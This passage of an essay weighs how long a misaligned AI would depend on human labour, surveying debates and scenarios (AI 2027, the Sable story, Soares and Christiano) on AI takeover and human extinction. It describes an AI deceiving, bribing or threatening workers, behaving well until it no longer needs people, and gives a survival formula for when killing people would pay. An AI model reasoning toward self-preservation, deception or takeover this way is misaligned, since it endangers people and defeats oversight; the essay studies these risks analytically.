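Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before then, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that more capable AI systems will be better at learning by reading and experiment, so they could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but argued that it will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.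 That takes time, and people may not want an unfinished system to practise on them.

Lee's example is less damaging to Cotra's forecast than it seems, because the experts in his story vanish before anyone has learned from them, whereas she imagines AI systems working beside them for years. But the example does show that the AI would need those years, and the experts' cooperation during them. An AI that removed the experts too early could be unable to restart its factory if it stopped.

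#### Scattered jobs and weak incentives

Many of the jobs in the chain are far apart. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99% of such work while a person stays nearby for the rest. Cotra agrees that specialised machines won't cover everything, but thinks general-purpose robots will, just as one language model learned to write essays, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time.

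The interviewer, Clara Collier, said that companies have a strong motive to automate chip factories. Lee wasn't sure. Automation would save the salaries of several thousand workers, but a factory wouldn't necessarily run much faster without them, and machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, and trained staff are hard to find elsewhere.

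Cotra's argument works better for a shortage of chip engineers than for the person at the Chilean mine. If a special robot cost $2 million to develop for that one site and saved $40,000 a year in wages (both figures are invented), the mine's owner would need 50 years to recover the cost. Businesses may therefore automate nearly everything and still leave people in thousands of small jobs, with no commercial reason to remove them. This seems the best argument that an AI would need people for a long time. A general-purpose robot would weaken it, because the same model could work at every mine. An AI that wanted independence for its own sake might also pay for the last few robots at a loss.

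The chain might also be much smaller than the present economy. Clark describes a plan that NASA researchers published in 2016 for starting an industry on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The first machines would be about as simple as those of the 1700s, and each generation would build better ones. But the researchers expected this to take a few decades, and the industry wouldn't make all its own electronics until the sixth and last generation. An AI population that started small would still need chips, which are the hardest thing for it to make.

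#### Machines that don't resemble robots

Cotra thinks AI might avoid much of this by inventing a different kind of machine. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots to do laboratory research, which might lead to tiny, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability.

Lee doesn't rule it out, but thinks it could take decades. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers are still far from building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A human finger heals after a cut, and no factory product does anything similar. The disagreement is partly about how much a superintelligence could work out without long experiments, and nobody can test that until one exists. Even on Cotra's account, the laboratory would probably need people at first.

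### Cameras and earpieces

An AI might need people's physical labor for longer than it needs their knowledge. Cotra therefore suggested an easier milestone than self-sufficiency, in which the AI supplies all the expertise and people wearing head cameras and earpieces do the unskilled physical work. The AI would still need somebody to pick up the right tool when told to, but it would no longer need a chip engineer.

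Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He and Cotra disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, along with millions of robots. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, and later said he wasn't sure whether it would be millions or even hundreds of millions, but that it would certainly be more than thousands.

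A rough calculation shows what each of them has to assume. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems; this calculation uses 30 million. If robots did 99% of their work, the rest would take 300,000 people working full time. But covering separate sites could take more people. If there were 200,000 sites (an invented number) and each needed one person present at all hours, each would need about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or 840,000 in total. To get down to 3,000 people, robots would have to do 99.99% of the work, and the remaining jobs would have to be close together or able to wait while someone travelled.

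How many people an AI needs depends more on how often its robots get stuck and how far away help is than on how much robots can do in general. It could need fewer people by abandoning remote mines, keeping large stocks of spare parts and gathering its factories in one region. Lee points out that it could also keep robots that break down every week, if it needed only a thousand of them and could keep repairing them.

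### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra are both watching humanoid robots. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but makers produced few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential to the work. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the chain, including arms bolted to a factory floor. She would forecast a later date if general-purpose robots made no progress over the next couple of years. She would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make.

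Humanoid shipments at least tripled in the year to mid-2026. Few of the robots do useful work yet, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems for the growth Lee described. Denain and Rivière consider the trend unusual for the same reason, and because it started from so few robots. Reports of humanoids running for months on ordinary factory shifts with few repairs would be stronger evidence than another record year for sales.

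Counting robots could mislead in another way. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a mathematical model of the robot population, distinguishes the day when humanoids match people in number from the day when production by robots matches conventional manufacturing. On that second day, conventional factories would still account for about half of production.

Cotra would most like someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI, from TSMC's factories to the power stations, and record what people and machines do at each step. Repeating this every year would show whether the number of people AI depends on is falling, and how fast. The survey would need to record what happens when people are absent as well as how many are employed, because a mine that needs a technician only twice a year still stops if nobody comes.

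## What the answer means for the risk of catastrophe

Some people find an AI's dependence on human workers reassuring, because workers can refuse and an AI that killed them would soon stop running. Others find it worrying, because an AI that has a use for people has a reason to bribe, deceive or threaten them. Both views are reasonable until machines can do the work. The AI then has less need to control people, but it has also lost its main practical reason to keep them alive.

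### How far dependence protects people

Refusing to help an AI works only if enough people refuse, and they have to know that there is something to refuse, which a power station's staff might not. In AISI's security exercise, a maintainer could see what an agent was asking for, and that one person's refusal was enough to keep out its harmful code because the agent needed that particular person. An AI that needs a thousand electricians can usually find others when a few say no.

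Dependence also protects only the people an AI needs. If about 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, as the earlier calculation assumed, they are less than 0.4% of the world's population. The AI would actually need many more people than that, because chip engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers, and few of these people would work well if their families were dying. But the total could still be much smaller than the world's population.

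An AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient on the day it killed people, either. It would need only enough machinery to last until it could build the rest. Stocks of fuel and spare parts would go further with nobody else using them, and a chip factory could stand idle for years. Let *s* be the chance that the AI could survive and rebuild alone. Let *r* be the chance that people, if it left them alive, would shut it down or build a rival that defeated it. An AI that cared only about its own survival would do better to kill them if:

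*s* > 1 − *r*

Suppose *s* is 30%. If *r* is 5%, attacking would be foolish, because the AI has a 95% chance of surviving if it does nothing. If people are about to switch it off and *r* rises to 80%, a 30% chance looks better than a 20% one. So dependence protects people least when they are trying hardest to stop the AI. (Killing isn't the only option, of course. A cornered AI might bargain first.)

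History shows that depending on people's work doesn't prevent abusing them. Slaveholders relied on enslaved people for most of what their estates produced, which gave them reason to keep those people alive but also to use violence to keep them working. An AI might find wages more practical, since frightened workers hide faults and look for ways to escape, and other people might notice the cruelty. Dependence therefore makes mass killing less likely and manipulation more likely, which is an improvement only if people eventually notice the manipulation.

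### Taking power without robots

Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, argues that an AI could seize control without any robots. Ord blames Hollywood and the media for the belief that it would need them. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to persuade millions of others to fight, rather than relying on their own physical strength. An AI that could entice or coerce people in the same way could leave the physical work to them.

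Ord describes how an AI could spread copies of itself, steal money and recruit people until it was about as powerful as a rich criminal underworld and harder to get rid of. Human criminals have already done each of these things. Going from there to control of the world is a far bigger step, and he offers several ways it might happen without settling on one. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares a large number of AI systems without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. It argues that people on Earth should worry in either case.

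Ord's examples are all people who succeeded. Many others have made speeches and never raised an army, so the examples show that words can be enough, but not how often. Dictators also had the advantage of being human. Their followers could see them and expected land, jobs or revenge in return for their support. An AI could make similar promises, or work through a human leader who took the credit.

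The same examples suggest that power held through other people is insecure. Some of Hitler's officers tried to kill him in 1944. An AI that ruled through human helpers would run a similar risk, and one of them might also expose it before it took power. It would therefore have good reason to replace them when it could.

### Two scenarios in which people come first

In two well-known scenarios, an AI uses people first and machines later. The first is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a race between America and China leads to human extinction. The second is the story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Scott Alexander summarises and criticises the story on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

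| | AI 2027, race ending | The Sable story |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI gains influence | Useful advice, lobbying and office politics | Theft, manipulation and human helpers |
| Why it doesn't attack early | People could probably still switch it off | Data centres would stop without maintenance |
| How it stops needing people | Workers build robot factories on its instructions | It gets enough automated factories, or invents nanotechnology |
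| What happens to people | It kills them when they are in the way | It kills them, or its industry does |

In AI 2027, the AI mostly follows the rules. Officials trust it because its advice is better than anyone else's, though AI 2027 says the story would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028, people who have lost their jobs to AI take very well-paid work in special economic zones, where the AI directs every detail of factory construction through their phones and glasses. By 2029 nearly everyone is obsolete and living on generous payments. In 2030, after robots have filled the zones and much of the ocean and have begun to build around the remaining towns, the AI kills people because they occupy land, about a year after it stopped needing their work.

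By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than Denain and Rivière's optimistic forecast for the end of 2030, though they didn't assume that a superintelligence would manage the expansion. Even with a superintelligence in charge, the factories would still need a supply of gearboxes.

Sable uses people more deceitfully. Some of its helpers believe it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. It could kill everyone early on but doesn't, because nobody would be left to look after the data centres. Instead it secretly causes a health crisis, and people respond by giving it more computing power and using AI throughout the economy. It also puts off becoming much more intelligent until it can be sure of keeping its goals, as Salib would expect.

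Alexander dislikes the story because it depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes one AI far more capable. He also thinks the hacking and disease are unnecessary, since investors would compete to build automated factories for an AI without being tricked. Although he helped write a rival story, AI 2027, he is probably right that a misaligned AI could get much of what it needed from people who were simply trying to make money.

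Neither scenario is evidence that events would go this way. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it also includes an ending in which humans stay in control. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. The word "unfalsifiable" is partly fair, because if a misaligned AI would behave well until it no longer needed anyone, years of good behaviour wouldn't tell people whether their AI was safe or just waiting. Other parts of the stories are easier to check, such as whether AI systems start directing large construction projects and whether robot factories multiply.

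### Could an AI rule and still need workers?

In a reply to Grace's essay on ants, one reader doubted that any AI would ever be strong enough to take control and still gain from keeping people as workers. The reader seems to think an AI clever enough to outwit humanity could also design something better than human hands. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold power while people still did key physical tasks.

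Cotra seems to be right, at least about the first few years. If Ord is correct, an AI could take power mostly through words and computer work. But it can't replace people without factories, and building enough robots would probably take years. An AI that won control before then would have to keep miners and electricians at work in the meantime.

The reader would be right if Ord were wrong and people could always defeat an AI that had no machines to fight for it. No AI could then take over until robots were plentiful, and by that point it might have little use for human workers. The claim is also more plausible if it means only that a ruling AI would gain from immediately *starting* to replace people, which Cotra could agree with.

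So it matters a great deal how long the AI would need people. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 2% chance of overthrowing it in each year of its rule. It would have a 90% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty, which is Lee's median forecast for self-sufficiency. In practice the yearly chance would change. It might fall as the AI got better at watching people, or jump when workers noticed what the robots were for. The AI also wouldn't need everyone's consent, since human rulers have often governed large populations with fairly few loyal soldiers and officials.

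### Would an AI kill people it didn't need?

An AI that had no use for people would still need some reason to kill them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that happy, healthy and free people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. In chess, a person working with an AI does better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Chess involves no physical work, so it is little evidence about jobs that do. But even if the claim is true of every job, it shows only that an AI would have no reason to employ people.

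In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives several reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to people might kill them. Living things contain energy it could use. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI attacked no one. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a second, and killing them would be easier than watching them all. The AI wouldn't keep people as trading partners once it could turn their matter into better ones. Horses survive in small numbers because some people like them, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI like people that way.

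Living things hold little energy compared with what sunlight supplies over time. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the life on a square metre of ground would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. By that estimate, an AI that burned all living things would get a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put it at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance." He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from growing faster, because industry that grew as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for people, and keeping it livable might delay the AI by about a month. By a rough calculation,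 if distant galaxies gradually passed out of the AI's reach over ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion of them by waiting a month.

With so little at stake, even a very weak preference for or against humans could decide whether an AI spared them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods that they don't believe in. An AI might spare humans out of a similarly faint concern.

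Christiano expects deaths for different reasons than Soares does. He worries most about war between AI systems, in which a few days' lead could decide the winner and neither side could protect people without risking defeat. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover, by carrying out threats or because it had no other way to make itself safe. Or an AI might want something that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. The first two dangers are greatest while AI systems are still fighting for control, when some of them probably still need human workers, but an AI that needed some people could still kill others to win.

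Soares replied that he was only explaining why an indifferent AI would kill people, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. He expects one AI to win quickly, which would leave little time for such wars. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But such an AI might remake humans to suit its taste, much as people who cared about nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering, and he doesn't count that as survival.

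Another commenter's rough estimate was at first that a takeover by a misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. That makes the chance of extinction after a takeover one in three. The commenter later lowered the first figure to 20%, which would make extinction about 13% likely if the two-thirds figure still held. Nobody has data on any of this, and the change shows how unsure even careful people are of these numbers.

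### When sparing people is cheap

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could easily keep people alive. A person needs about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. But *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that the AI would use the power this way only if it preferred that to every other use. Similarly, most people could easily afford sugar for the nearest anthill, but hardly anyone feeds it.

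People destroy ant nests that are in the way of a road and ignore most of the others, because they have no use for most of the ground that ants live in. An AI that treated people like this would leave many of them alone until its industry needed their land. How long that took would depend on how fast the industry grew and whether it moved into space.

How much an AI gives up by sparing people also depends on when it has to do so. The energy in people's food alone comes to 800 gigawatts. That would be about one part in 480 trillion of the power available to an AI that had surrounded the Sun, but it is more than a fifth of the world's electricity supply today. Growing the food also takes over two-fifths of the habitable land. Christiano's tiny fractions are shares of everything the AI could eventually have. An AI that was patient and safe from rivals would find them a convincing reason to spare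 people, but one that was short of power stations and expected a war next year might not.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did the work, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people, even if nobody intended this. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. An army of obedient machines would fire on a crowd if ordered to, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

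These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed human workers might lobby for land and electricity to go to data centres, and citizens would have less money to oppose them. So the protection that people get from being needed could disappear even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, thinks people could go extinct by losing to AI agents with goals of their own in many small and familiar ways. People use their abilities to gain influence by earning salaries, investing, forming alliances and persuading others, and more capable agents could beat them at all of these. Grace accepts that losing jobs alone would probably not lead to extinction, but she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at politics.

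Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. But they live among workers who are related to them and expect to grow old themselves, and the police and judges who protect their savings are human. People as a whole would not have the same support from AI systems.

One objection is that feeding people would be cheap in a rich economy, so a country that looked after them needn't fall far behind one that didn't. In a simple model, a country that reinvests everything doubles its output every year, while a second country starts at the same size but spends 5% of its initial output on its people each year. After ten years the second country is only 5% smaller. If it instead spends 5% of its *current* output each year, so that people share in the growth, it ends up 22% smaller. Competition would therefore put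 little pressure on countries to let people starve, but more pressure on them to stop people's incomes from rising with the rest of the economy.

The low cost of feeding people doesn't give them control over whoever feeds them, though. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the payment that residents receive from the state's oil fund to $1,022, about half the amount under the usual formula. Two years later voters elected a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount. People who lived on payments from an economy run by AI would need their votes to still determine who sets those payments.
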